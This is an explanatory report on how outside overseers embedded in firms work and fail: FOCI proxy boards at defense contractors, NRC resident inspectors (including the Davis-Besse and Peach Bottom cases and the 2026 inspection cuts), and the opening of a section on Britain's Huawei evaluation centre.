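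This ranking would have little effect if the owner could dismiss anyone who applied it. Leonardo can remove a proxy holder for gross negligence or willful misconduct, but only after giving DCSA at least 20 days' notice. It can also seek a proxy holder's removal for violating the agreement, but DCSA decides. Those violations include failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests.

The agreement does less to keep proxy holders independent of the company itself. Townsend and Krieg have been directors since 2009, and after 17 years a director may see things much as the managers do. This is a common worry about overseers, often called capture. Long service can also help, since a director who knows the business well may notice what a newcomer would miss. But under the 2025 agreement the owner can reappoint a serving proxy holder without DCSA's approval, so DCSA has given up a regular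 opportunity to judge whether a long-serving director is still independent.

### GAO's 2005 review

The most detailed public review of how well the government supervises these arrangements appears to be a GAO report from July 2005. GAO examined 27 case files, interviewed officials and contractors, and concluded that the Defense Security Service couldn't ensure that its oversight was sufficient.

The main weakness was that the agency depended on companies to report their own foreign ties. One contractor hired a foreign national as its president, and the agency found out nine months later from the company's website. Another had a foreign national on its board for 15 months before GAO's auditors noticed. A third reported a subcontract with a foreign company 21 months late. The agency could have identified a company's president or directors with little investigation, so it's hard to be confident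 that it would have found a tie that someone was trying to hide.

GAO also found two companies that had apparently continued classified work after foreign takeovers without any protective agreement, one for at least six months and the other for two. Officials at both said the agency had not suspended their clearances, although the rules at the time required it to. Some field offices rarely suspended a company that was cooperating, while others said they would suspend one as soon as they learned of the problem. The current contractor rules are more lenient and expressly let a company keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith.

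The agency's field staff had trouble understanding the companies they supervised. They had to trace ownership through layers of subsidiaries and loan agreements, but the agency didn't require any financial or legal training. Field offices also lacked access to commercial databases of company information. Two staff members told GAO they had not held the required annual meetings, one with a company under a proxy agreement and the other with one under a security control agreement.

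Nobody at headquarters knew how many companies were operating under protective measures. The agency tracked special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts centrally, but kept records of other protective measures in paper files around the country. It also didn't combine the annual compliance reports to look for trends. A 2004 counterintelligence report had warned of growing attempts to collect information by email, yet officials said some protective measures had no provision for monitoring email.

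The Pentagon rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly accepted the other. It argued that better data on the timing of foreign deals would not help protect classified information. GAO replied that without such data the agency would be operating on "blind faith".

GAO had the stronger argument, since a proxy board can't protect a company if the government doesn't know that the company needs one. Still, 27 files can't show how common these failures were, and GAO's examples concern late reports and missing safeguards, not a foreign owner who obtained secrets. The examples also reveal more about how the government supervised the companies than about whether outside directors did their jobs once appointed.

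### What is known about violations

There is little public evidence on that last point. Companies report breaches to DCSA each year, but the Leonardo DRS agreement, for example, doesn't require anyone to publish those reports. The absence of well-known scandals is therefore weak evidence that proxy boards work, since DCSA may be handling their failures quietly.

A later GAO report, covered by FedScoop, found that the Pentagon still relied on contractors to report their own ownership and had not assessed the resulting risks across all its agencies. In the cases GAO described, three manufacturers illegally exported military drawings and blueprints. These findings are a reason to distrust self-reporting, but they concern ownership risks in defense procurement generally, not the performance of outside directors.

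Evidence from another program suggests that companies sometimes break this kind of agreement. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers, also negotiates security agreements with companies. Government agencies made 40 site visits in 2025 to check compliance and found violations on a number of them, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. The committee doesn't appear to have fined anyone that year, but it does publish a yearly account, so outsiders can see that inspections happen and uncover problems.

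There seems to be no public count of FOCI agreements in force. The closest available figures come from a planning document in which DCSA put its workload at about 2,500 companies, with counterintelligence reviews of more than 200 companies under FOCI each year. These figures measure work done, so the number of agreements could be quite different.

DCSA expected that workload to grow to 43,000 companies and 4,300 counterintelligence reviews a year, because Congress wants checks on foreign ownership to reach beyond classified work. It planned to increase its analysts from 10 to 80 and cut the time for each review from 25 days to 12, so each analyst would handle more than twice as many reviews as before. GAO's 2005 findings and the shortage of field staff it found in 2026 are reasons to doubt that the quality of the checks would hold up.

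In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed a rule to carry out this expansion by extending FOCI disclosures and remedies to unclassified defense contracts worth more than $5 million (Crowell & Moring, *Proposed DFARS Rule Could Require Disclosures and Mitigation Related to Foreign Ownership*, 2026). The Pentagon estimated that such a rule would have covered an average of 3,774 contractors a year between 2022 and 2024 (Mondaq, *The Pentagon Enters Its Mitigation Era*).

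The rule could cover an AI company with foreign investors even if the company never sought a clearance. However, it might not cover many sales of AI services, because the new terms would apply to purchases under the government's commercial procedures only if a senior official identified a risk to national security or sensitive data. The proposal also gives no guidance on which remedies a company without a clearance would have to accept.

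## Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

Defense contractors pay the security officers and proxy holders who oversee them from inside. At American nuclear power plants, government employees called resident inspectors provide this oversight. They work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but have permanent offices at the plants, and every operating plant has at least two inspectors.

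The legal basis for oversight is the operating license from the NRC. Every commercial reactor needs one, so owners can't opt out as defense contractors can. The NRC hires and pays the resident inspectors, though much of its budget comes from fees on the companies it regulates.

### From a pilot program to two inspectors per plant

Inspectors used to travel to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records, so the government depended heavily on what plant owners had written down. From June 1974 to October 1976, the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran a trial that placed two inspectors near four reactor sites. By the end, the inspectors were spending more time at the plants and knew them better. Evaluators found no clear evidence that the inspectors had lost their objectivity, but two people were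 too few to be sure.

*Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) describes four permanent arrangements that the NRC then considered. The agency could base an inspector near a cluster of plants, put at least one full-time inspector at each site, inspect around the clock, or add constant monitoring of the control room. It chose one full-time inspector per site, which it expected to more than double the time on site for 30% more money. Round-the-clock inspection would have cost much more without making inspectors more useful to the same degree. The NRC recognized that its choice carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because a lone inspector would deal with the company's staff every day.

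The first 20 residents started in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC came under heavy pressure to expand the program. That July it decided to put at least two residents at most sites. The expansion left the regional offices short of experienced inspectors, and budget limits delayed the second resident at many sites. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum 2014). The NRC put the total at about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

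Plant owners liked the program. They told interviewers that resident inspectors might make the public more comfortable with nuclear power, but as Greher and colleagues report, they were unwilling to say that the inspectors made the plants safer.

### GAO's early doubts

Congress asked GAO to examine the program in its second year. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) supports the idea but lists several weaknesses. GAO had to rely on interviews and judgment because the NRC had no definitive way to measure whether its inspections worked.

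GAO expected resident inspectors to find it hard to stay objective. An inspector would soon be on first-name terms with much of the staff and might feel part of the organization. The inspector might defend the plant against outside critics, since a complaint about the plant could look like a complaint about the inspection. The NRC tried to prevent this with a code of conduct that restricted friendships, including those with families the inspector's children got to know. GAO considered a strict code necessary but worried that it would drive inspectors away, because plant employees might be the only people in town with similar interests.

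Round-the-clock coverage would have taken five or six inspectors per plant. GAO thought this unnecessary as long as residents only observed and reported. Most maintenance and testing happened during the day, and a resident who lived nearby could reach the plant within minutes of an accident.

GAO wanted residents to watch work in progress because regional inspectors already read the records. But the NRC gave residents long lists of routine checks, many of them paperwork. One resident feared that these "cookbook" procedures left too little time to pursue real problems.

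GAO also thought that residents made unannounced visits less important, except for checking security. Regional inspectors had struggled to surprise plants because managers could usually predict when an inspection was due, and getting through the gate could take 30 minutes, long enough for a warning to spread. This seems a good argument for residents in general, since a company can hide problems during a visit much more easily than it can hide them every day.

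NRC officials disagreed about what a resident should do in an accident. Some thought a resident in the control room should only observe, even after seeing that a safety valve was open when it should be closed, while others wanted the resident to take a more active role. Nobody GAO contacted thought a resident should ever take control of a plant.

### What residents do, and what the law lets them see

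On a typical day, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch operators adjust the reactor's systems. They walk through parts of the plant to look for problems, observe tests and repairs of important equipment, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. Some inspections take place at night or on weekends. Residents also give the NRC its first assessment of any accident or unusual event.

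Resident inspectors' legal rights come from section 50.70 of the NRC's rules, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The plant's owner must provide office space, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment. Residents have "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, but they must identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. At a power reactor, the owner must make sure that employees and contractors don't tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

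Residents spend part of their time reviewing the plant's corrective action program, the company's system for recording problems and tracking repairs. Its records can show what the company knew about a fault, when it knew, and whether the repair worked. But a problem appears there only if someone at the company records it, so residents can also look at the equipment themselves and talk to the people who maintain it.

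Employees can also bring safety allegations directly to a resident inspector. This is easier than calling a hotline because the inspector works in the same building and probably already understands the equipment.

### How one finding moves through the Reactor Oversight Process

Suppose a resident inspector finds that workers reassembled a backup cooling pump incorrectly and that it would not have run in an emergency. The inspector promptly tells the plant's operators, and the company must fix the pump regardless of how the NRC rates the mistake. The NRC rates such mistakes through the Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in 2000 because many people considered the previous system subjective and inconsistent.

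The NRC first decides whether the company fell short of a standard it should have met, and whether the failure was "more than minor". Minor problems don't go into public inspection reports. Under criteria the NRC approved in 2026, a problem generally needs some actual impact to count as more than minor. The broken pump would qualify because it could not function, but a pump that still worked with less safety margin would not.

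The finding then gets a color. For most equipment faults, the color depends on how much the fault raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core:

- Green means an increase of less than one in a million, which the NRC considers very low significance.
- White means an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000.
- Yellow means an increase between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.
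- Red means anything higher.

The color of the finding about the pump would depend on how long the pump was broken and whether other pumps could have replaced it. The vast majority of findings are Green, and most don't need a detailed calculation. Other methods apply to areas such as security and emergency planning, where the probability of core damage would be hard to estimate.

If the pump finding is Green, the company fixes the problem through its corrective action program and little else happens. A finding of White or above goes into the "action matrix", a table that combines findings with performance data such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The matrix has five columns, and a plant in the first receives only the standard "baseline" inspections. A White finding usually moves the plant to the second column, which brings an extra inspection. Plants in later columns receive more inspections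 and attention from more senior officials, and the NRC doesn't allow a plant in the fifth column to operate.

The NRC softened these rules in early 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. White findings that a company identifies itself no longer count in the matrix, although inspectors still follow them up. The exemption gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes. Several White findings together also no longer move a plant from the second column to the third, so a company with many moderate problems may now attract less scrutiny.

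A resident inspector can't order a shutdown. The plant's operators can shut the reactor down, and the license requires them to do so if certain safety equipment stays out of service for too long. If they refuse, the NRC's commissioners, or senior officials acting for them, can issue a formal order. The resident's main power is to alert those officials quickly and with firsthand evidence.

### Safeguards against capture

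Greher and colleagues considered a second inspector at the same site the best of the NRC's several measures to prevent capture. The two can question each other's judgment when it becomes complacent, and each has company from outside the plant's staff.

The NRC also limits residents to seven years at a plant. It discourages them from attending social events that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with the plant's staff or contractors. In the early 1980s, the NRC suspended a regional inspector for 30 days without pay for accepting free show tickets from a utility employee, and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant again.

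GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* includes that case and reproduces the NRC's instructions to supervisors in its regional offices, who had to look for patterns in a resident's work. Warning signs were repeatedly accepting the company's account without checking it, leaving out facts that supported a valid safety concern, and becoming defensive when the NRC criticized the plant. Repeated hostility toward the company also counted as a loss of objectivity.

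These signs are sensible, but a supervisor who knows the plant mainly through the resident's reports may struggle to notice what they omit. GAO suggested more frequent visits by supervisors, a new supervisor every three years, and two-week assignments at other plants. One resident told GAO that seeing other plants helped with subjective questions, such as how clean a plant should be.

The NRC still tracks whether residents get this wider experience. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the NRC's measure of "objectivity through diverse experience" was red, the worst rating, in 2025. The NRC blamed a government shutdown late in the year and expected the rating to recover. Seven resident offices also fell below 90% of their intended staffing, although this was an improvement on previous years.

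### Why the limit rose from five years to seven

The NRC has repeatedly changed how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant. It started with a limit of three years and extended it to five in 1981, partly because it had not found objectivity to be a problem. In 1983, GAO argued against any compulsory limit. Residents told GAO that they needed one or two years to learn a plant, and some said it took a couple of years before they began to see patterns in isolated faults that revealed deeper problems. Moving would also cost a resident about $7,700 on average, so some might resign instead. The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984 but restored the five-year limit in 1988.

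GAO also asked other countries about their practices. France, Germany and Japan had no resident inspectors. Canada had stationed two at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator said it had not identified any potential cases of lost objectivity. This is mildly reassuring, but the regulator was assessing its own inspectors, and an inspector's gradual adoption of a company's outlook may go unnoticed.

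The evidence behind the seven-year limit is in SECY-97-285, a staff paper titled *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), which compared the residents of April 1994 with those of November 1997. Junior residents' average time at their current plant had fallen from 1.8 years to 1.4, and senior residents' from 2.3 to 2.1. The share of residents leaving the program each year rose from 11% in fiscal year 1994 to 22% in 1997. Seventeen left the NRC entirely in 1997, compared with four in 1994.

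These figures show that the NRC was losing experience, but they are weak evidence that a longer limit would help. Most junior residents were probably leaving their plants well before five years, often for promotions. The figures also don't measure whether inspectors remain objective in their sixth and seventh years. Callan thought the five-year limit seemed to have helped with objectivity.

The immediate reason for the change was to save money. The NRC's budget proposal suspended the five-year limit for two years, which would save $1.75 million in moving costs, and described the suspension as a possible pilot for longer stays. A seven-year limit may well be a good compromise, given how long it takes to learn a plant, but the NRC appears to have adopted it without much evidence about capture.

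### The vote of March 25, 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to find ways to improve its inspection program. In May 2025 an executive order from President Trump directed the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on plants. The NRC's staff responded with a plan, which Michael King presented to the commissioners in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Together with changes made in 2025 and a separate proposal on security, the plan would cut annual baseline inspection hours at a typical two-reactor site by 38%.

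| Subject of inspection | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance data, corrective action and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan on March 25 with two important changes, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). They kept a regular team inspection of each plant's corrective action program, which the staff had wanted to abolish, but reduced it from four inspectors every two years to two inspectors every three years. They also scheduled a new 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years instead of annually, as the staff had proposed.

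In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy put the surviving team inspection at 35 hours a year. If nothing else changed, the commissioners' two edits would cut the total by roughly 42%, to about 1,160 hours. The NRC still uses the 38% figure.

Each plant keeps two residents. Their own baseline work falls by a net 232 hours, and they will use the time to help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to handle. They will also fill in when a plant needs extra inspections, because the NRC expects to have fewer regional inspectors available.

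The NRC's main reason for the cuts is that plants have become safer. King reports that events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have occurred at about half their early rate, and findings above Green have been about 70% less common since 2015 than in the 15 years before. Some of the decline in findings came from changes to how the NRC rated security problems, but the general improvement seems real. The NRC also argues that many of the inspections it is cutting rarely found anything important.

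### Objections to the cuts

It's unclear how much of the improvement would have happened with fewer inspections. Plants may have become safe enough to need less oversight, or safe partly because inspectors kept checking them. King concedes that the trends can't show exactly how many hours the NRC needs.

Some of the most detailed criticism came from two commissioners who voted for most of the plan. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Bradley Crowell called it somewhat misleading to suggest that inspection hours had barely changed since 2000. Hours had peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, so the program had already shrunk considerably.

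Crowell also rejected the staff's argument for ending the corrective action team inspection. In ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the relevant procedure, and none of the twelve White findings came from the team inspection. Crowell replied that the team's purpose was to check whether a company could find and fix its own problems before they became serious. Such a check could be valuable even if it never produced a White finding. The team inspection also brings in people who don't work at the plant every day, which helps guard against capture of the residents.

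This check matters more now that the NRC has raised the threshold for reporting a problem. Some faults that inspectors would once have described in public reports will appear only in the company's own records. Crowell cites an internal dissent by NRC staff, which warned that the higher threshold and the loss of the team inspection would together allow small problems to grow unnoticed. The commissioners partly met this objection by keeping a smaller team inspection, but they rejected the yearly engineering check that Crowell had insisted on.

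In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Matthew Marzano (2026) worried that the plan places too many demands on residents and makes the NRC more dependent on companies to correct themselves. Some older evidence supports the first concern. In a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general, only 52% of residents felt they got timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. Lochbaum, who once taught reactor technology at the NRC, recalls a new graduate who trained on one type of reactor and was promptly sent to inspect another. The commissioners have ordered extra training for residents who take over specialists' work.

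The NRC is also losing staff. Crowell told senators in May that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). In their decision, the commissioners asked for a plan to move regional inspectors into licensing work "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing." Crowell pointed out that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had blamed a similar preoccupation with licensing new plants.

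Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, is as concerned about White House control of the NRC as about inspection hours. She told Ella Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, that Japan's Fukushima disaster followed years of collusion and self-inspection, and that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident, because the industry takes safety seriously, but thought inspectors would miss things.

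The separate security decision shifts more of the checking to the companies. The NRC has staged mock attacks on each plant every three years to test its guards. After the current round, companies will run these exercises while NRC inspectors watch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticizes the change. A company that helps design its own test has an incentive to make it easier, though the NRC will still be able to see the result.

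The NRC has promised to study the combined effect of the changes, with one major assessment due by December 2028. It could restore inspections if safety declined significantly. But the higher reporting threshold will make it hard to judge whether safety has declined, because it should reduce the number of Green findings whether or not plants are getting safer. A September 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated its reforms' cumulative effects.

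Further cuts could come with less debate. Morgan Lewis explains that the commissioners have decided the staff can generally make future changes to the oversight process by notifying the commission, without a vote. The promise of two residents per plant covers only today's large reactors, and the NRC has not decided whether the next generation of reactors will have residents.

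## What resident inspectors missed at Davis-Besse and Peach Bottom

In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the top of its reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety problem at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident. Resident inspectors had seen many of the signs over several years. Fifteen years earlier, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, control room operators slept on duty for months before the NRC learned of it from a tip.

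### How acid ate through the vessel head

The top of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel, called the vessel head, was a steel cap 18 feet across and more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, or nozzles, passed through it, most of them for the control rods that regulate the nuclear reaction. The cooling water inside the vessel contained boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. When this water leaks, it usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm. But if the acid stays wet, it can dissolve carbon steel at up to four inches a year.

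At Davis-Besse, a nozzle cracked along its length and began to leak. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later estimated the leak at about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the unexplained leakage the NRC allowed from the whole cooling system, although the rules allowed none through the vessel itself. NRC inspectors concluded afterwards that the resulting corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

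The company discovered the damage by luck. It had shut the plant down on February 16, 2002, to refuel and check the nozzles for cracks. On March 5, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, a nozzle tipped sideways as workers withdrew a repair machine from it. The solid steel around the nozzle should have made this impossible. Beside the nozzle, workers found a cavity with an area of 20 to 30 square inches that went through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel.

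Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurized water. The lining was never designed to hold that pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup safety systems had also failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the vessel head gave way.

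### The corroded valve of 1998

An inspector at the same plant had already dealt successfully with a smaller case of acid damage. In 1998, boric acid corroded the nuts that held together a valve in the cooling system. One of the eight dissolved completely and another lost 93% of its metal. The company had fitted carbon steel nuts when it should have used stainless steel.

The senior resident inspector carried out the NRC's special inspection of the valve alone. In August 1999 the NRC cited the company for using the wrong material and for failing to correct the problem effectively. The company promised to improve its program for controlling boric acid and to train its staff.

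This is a fair example of what a resident can achieve, though the inspector may not have been the first to notice the corrosion, since the company also filed its own report on it. But the NRC didn't check after the citation that the company had kept its promises, and some of the employees who later worked on the vessel head never received the training.

### What the inspectors saw

Between 1998 and 2002 there were several signs of a leak inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. The company traced most of this to a faulty relief valve, which it repaired in 1999. Leakage then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, still several times the old level.

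Boric acid also coated the building's air coolers. Workers had seldom needed to clean them before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters too, which normally lasted a month. At one point in 1999, the company planned to replace the filters every other day.

In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown powder. A laboratory identified it as rust and said it probably came from a very small steam leak. The rust was perhaps the most important clue, because it meant that the acid was corroding steel.

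The residents knew about all these signs and discussed the leakage or its effects in five consecutive inspection reports, covering February to September 1999. GAO notes that the NRC, in reports from that summer and fall, treated the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel."

The best chance to find the cavity came in April 2000, when the plant shut down to refuel. Employees photographed red-brown deposits up to an inch and a half thick on the vessel head and wrote a report about them. A company official said he had shown one of the resident inspectors a report with such photographs. The inspector told GAO he didn't remember it but wouldn't have considered the condition significant anyway.

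The senior resident told the NRC task force that he had known about boric acid on the head but remembered it as white crystals. He didn't follow it up or tell his supervisor, partly because his inspection of the corroded valve had left him with a good opinion of the company's plans for controlling acid.

### Why nobody followed up the signs

The inspectors could see the rust without understanding what it meant. All those the task force interviewed about training in boric acid corrosion said they had none. The leakage was also below the NRC's limit, and the company always had a plausible explanation. It kept blaming leaking flanges above the vessel head even after it checked them in 1999 and found no leaks.

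Some of the information did reach the regional office. The residents' supervisor there noted the clogged filters and the cooler cleanings many times in his daily log over about three years. He said he usually raised such matters at the region's morning meeting. Most of the senior managers didn't remember hearing about them, and nobody told the residents to investigate further.

The NRC's regional office was short of staff and preoccupied with other plants in long shutdowns. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector from November 1998 to October 1999. It received 1,422 hours of inspection in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites. The NRC looked at Davis-Besse less closely because it considered the plant a good performer, which made the agency less likely to discover that the plant was performing badly.

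The Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in April 2000, initially made the problem harder to see. Inspection reports now left out minor issues, so the leakage no longer appeared in them. The plant received only Green ratings until the company found the cavity.

In 2001 an NRC team inspected the corrective action program. Its list of possible cases included the acid deposits on the vessel head, but the team screened cases by one-line summaries, and the summary for the deposits didn't mention their color or quantity. The team chose other cases. This history is a reason to worry about the NRC's 2026 decisions to raise the reporting threshold and shrink the same team inspection.

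### The shutdown order the NRC dropped

In the spring of 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, which can make a nozzle break off. That August, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. An inspection meant shutting down, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled Davis-Besse at the end of March 2002. But all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles.

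NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. In late November they told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the operating temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke, and shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing," according to GAO, and the NRC later learned that the operator would have had other duties.

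NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak before they could order a shutdown, although only a shutdown could provide that proof. They also relied on an estimate, as reconstructed by GAO, that cracked nozzles raised the yearly probability of core damage by about 1 in 18,500. Under its own guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a license change that added more than 1 in 100,000. The estimate also left out corrosion, so it understated the danger.

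The NRC (2004) replied that GAO was wrong to say the estimate exceeded accepted levels, and officials argued that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The commissioners unanimously rejected most of the report. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Chairman Meserve (2003) accepted one of the inspector general's five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." GAO could not settle the question because the NRC had kept no record of the key meetings. The NRC's own guidance required such records, so their absence weakens its defense.

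If the aim was to save FirstEnergy money, it failed, because the plant stayed closed until March 2004 and the shutdown cost the company about $640 million.

### What the company concealed

The task force also compared what FirstEnergy had told the NRC in late 2001 with the company's own records and videotapes. The two accounts differed on how much acid had covered the vessel head and how thoroughly anyone had inspected it. The company had shown officials still pictures of clean nozzles, but not its footage of red-brown deposits near the center of the head. In April 2001 it had told an NRC commissioner that it cleaned the head during previous refueling shutdowns, but it had only partly cleaned it during each of the last three.

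The concealment was partial. Slides from November 2001 acknowledged that acid would hide some nozzles, and a former manager said he had told NRC staff that some deposits remained. Some employees may have believed the official story, since an internal newsletter and a quality audit reported that the cleaning had succeeded.

In a January 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million, on top of a $5.45 million fine from the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees.

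These deceptions were serious, but most of the delay had other causes. The task force thought that accurate information in the fall of 2001 might have led the NRC to the damage a few months sooner. It also thought the NRC might have found the damage in the spring of 2000 if its inspectors had asked more questions about the deposits, so the NRC's own inattention probably delayed the discovery by almost two years. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, a memo by the inspector general (Bell, 2004), calls the NRC's work during the 2000 shutdown an "institutional failure."

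### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

As of 2004, Peach Bottom was the only operating plant the NRC had ordered to shut down in its 28-year history. On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received information that operators there were sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, to shut down the one reactor that was running.

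According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), investigators had established that for at least five months, members of Peach Bottom's control room staff had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. Shift supervisors were among them, and plant managers either knew or should have known. Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) adds that staff had played video games and sometimes left the control room unattended.

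The notice traces the case to the tip and mentions no earlier warning from a resident inspector. This isn't surprising, because the NRC had decided in the 1970s not to inspect plants around the clock, and the residents would usually have been at home during the night shift. Even an inspector who came in at 3 a.m. might have found everyone awake, since someone could quickly wake a sleeping colleague when the door opened.

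After the tip, the NRC kept inspectors in the control room almost continuously, with two on each evening and night shift so they could relieve each other. On the fifth night, operators noticed that one inspector was having trouble staying awake. NRC investigators didn't substantiate a claim that an operator had to wake him twice, but they concluded that he had been in danger of falling asleep and had left the room to revive himself. Constant observation is evidently hard to sustain even for a week. It also couldn't reveal what the operators had done over the previous five months, so the NRC had to investigate and question people.

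In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million. It also fined 33 current and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. This was the first time it had penalized individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The commissioners allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. By then the company had changed its management up to the chief executive and recruited about half of its new managers from outside. It had also planned a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported.

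The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the shutdown with the NRC's much milder response to sleeping at Peach Bottom in 2007, and finds no apparent reason for the difference.

### Visible damage and hidden conduct

The NRC acted within a week at Peach Bottom, where people had seen operators breaking a clear rule. At Davis-Besse, it had only a strong inference from cracks at similar reactors, and it negotiated. A resident inspector who understood what the rust meant might have supplied the missing evidence, but would still have needed managers willing to close a plant they thought well of.

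Being on site gave the residents at Davis-Besse a good view of the plant's physical condition. With better training and more support from the regional office, they would probably have found the leak. Being on site helped much less against people with something to hide. Sleeping operators can wake up when an inspector arrives, and a manager can choose which pictures to show, just as an AI company's executives could choose which logs to show.

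Employees are often better placed to notice such things. Whoever tipped off the NRC about Peach Bottom evidently knew what happened there at night. At Davis-Besse, too, people inside the company raised concerns that pointed toward the leak. In 1998 a worker assigned to repair an air cooler worried about breathing boric acid dust without a respirator. The company confirmed there was acid on the cooler but didn't identify its source. Another concern, about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the vessel head in 2000, apparently never went through the company's ombudsman program as it should have. In February 2001 an NRC team looked at whether employees felt free to raise safety concerns and commented favorably on the plant.

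## Britain's inspection centre for Huawei software

Britain created the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) to inspect software in its telephone and internet networks, which is harder to observe than the equipment and operators that nuclear inspectors mostly watch. The centre opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to find security flaws in equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that is one of the world's largest telecommunications suppliers. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but British intelligence officials had the final say over which products it examined.

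### How Huawei came to pay for its own inspectors

In 2003 BT, which runs large parts of Britain's network, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply equipment for a £10 billion upgrade. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials didn't raise the security question with ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). They knew the government had legal powers to intervene, but thought using them would do too much damage to trade and diplomacy.

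The main fear was that the Chinese state could exploit flaws in Huawei's equipment to intercept or disrupt British communications. Huawei denied having direct links with the Chinese government or military. By 2010 it was selling to several British operators, and the British government proposed the centre to manage the risk. Huawei had a commercial reason to agree, since a good record in Britain could help it win over other governments.

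The British government had less power over Huawei than the NRC has over a nuclear plant, because the centre existed under a written agreement and operators didn't have to use it. In 2013 only three of the five British operators that bought from Huawei used it.

### Who worked there

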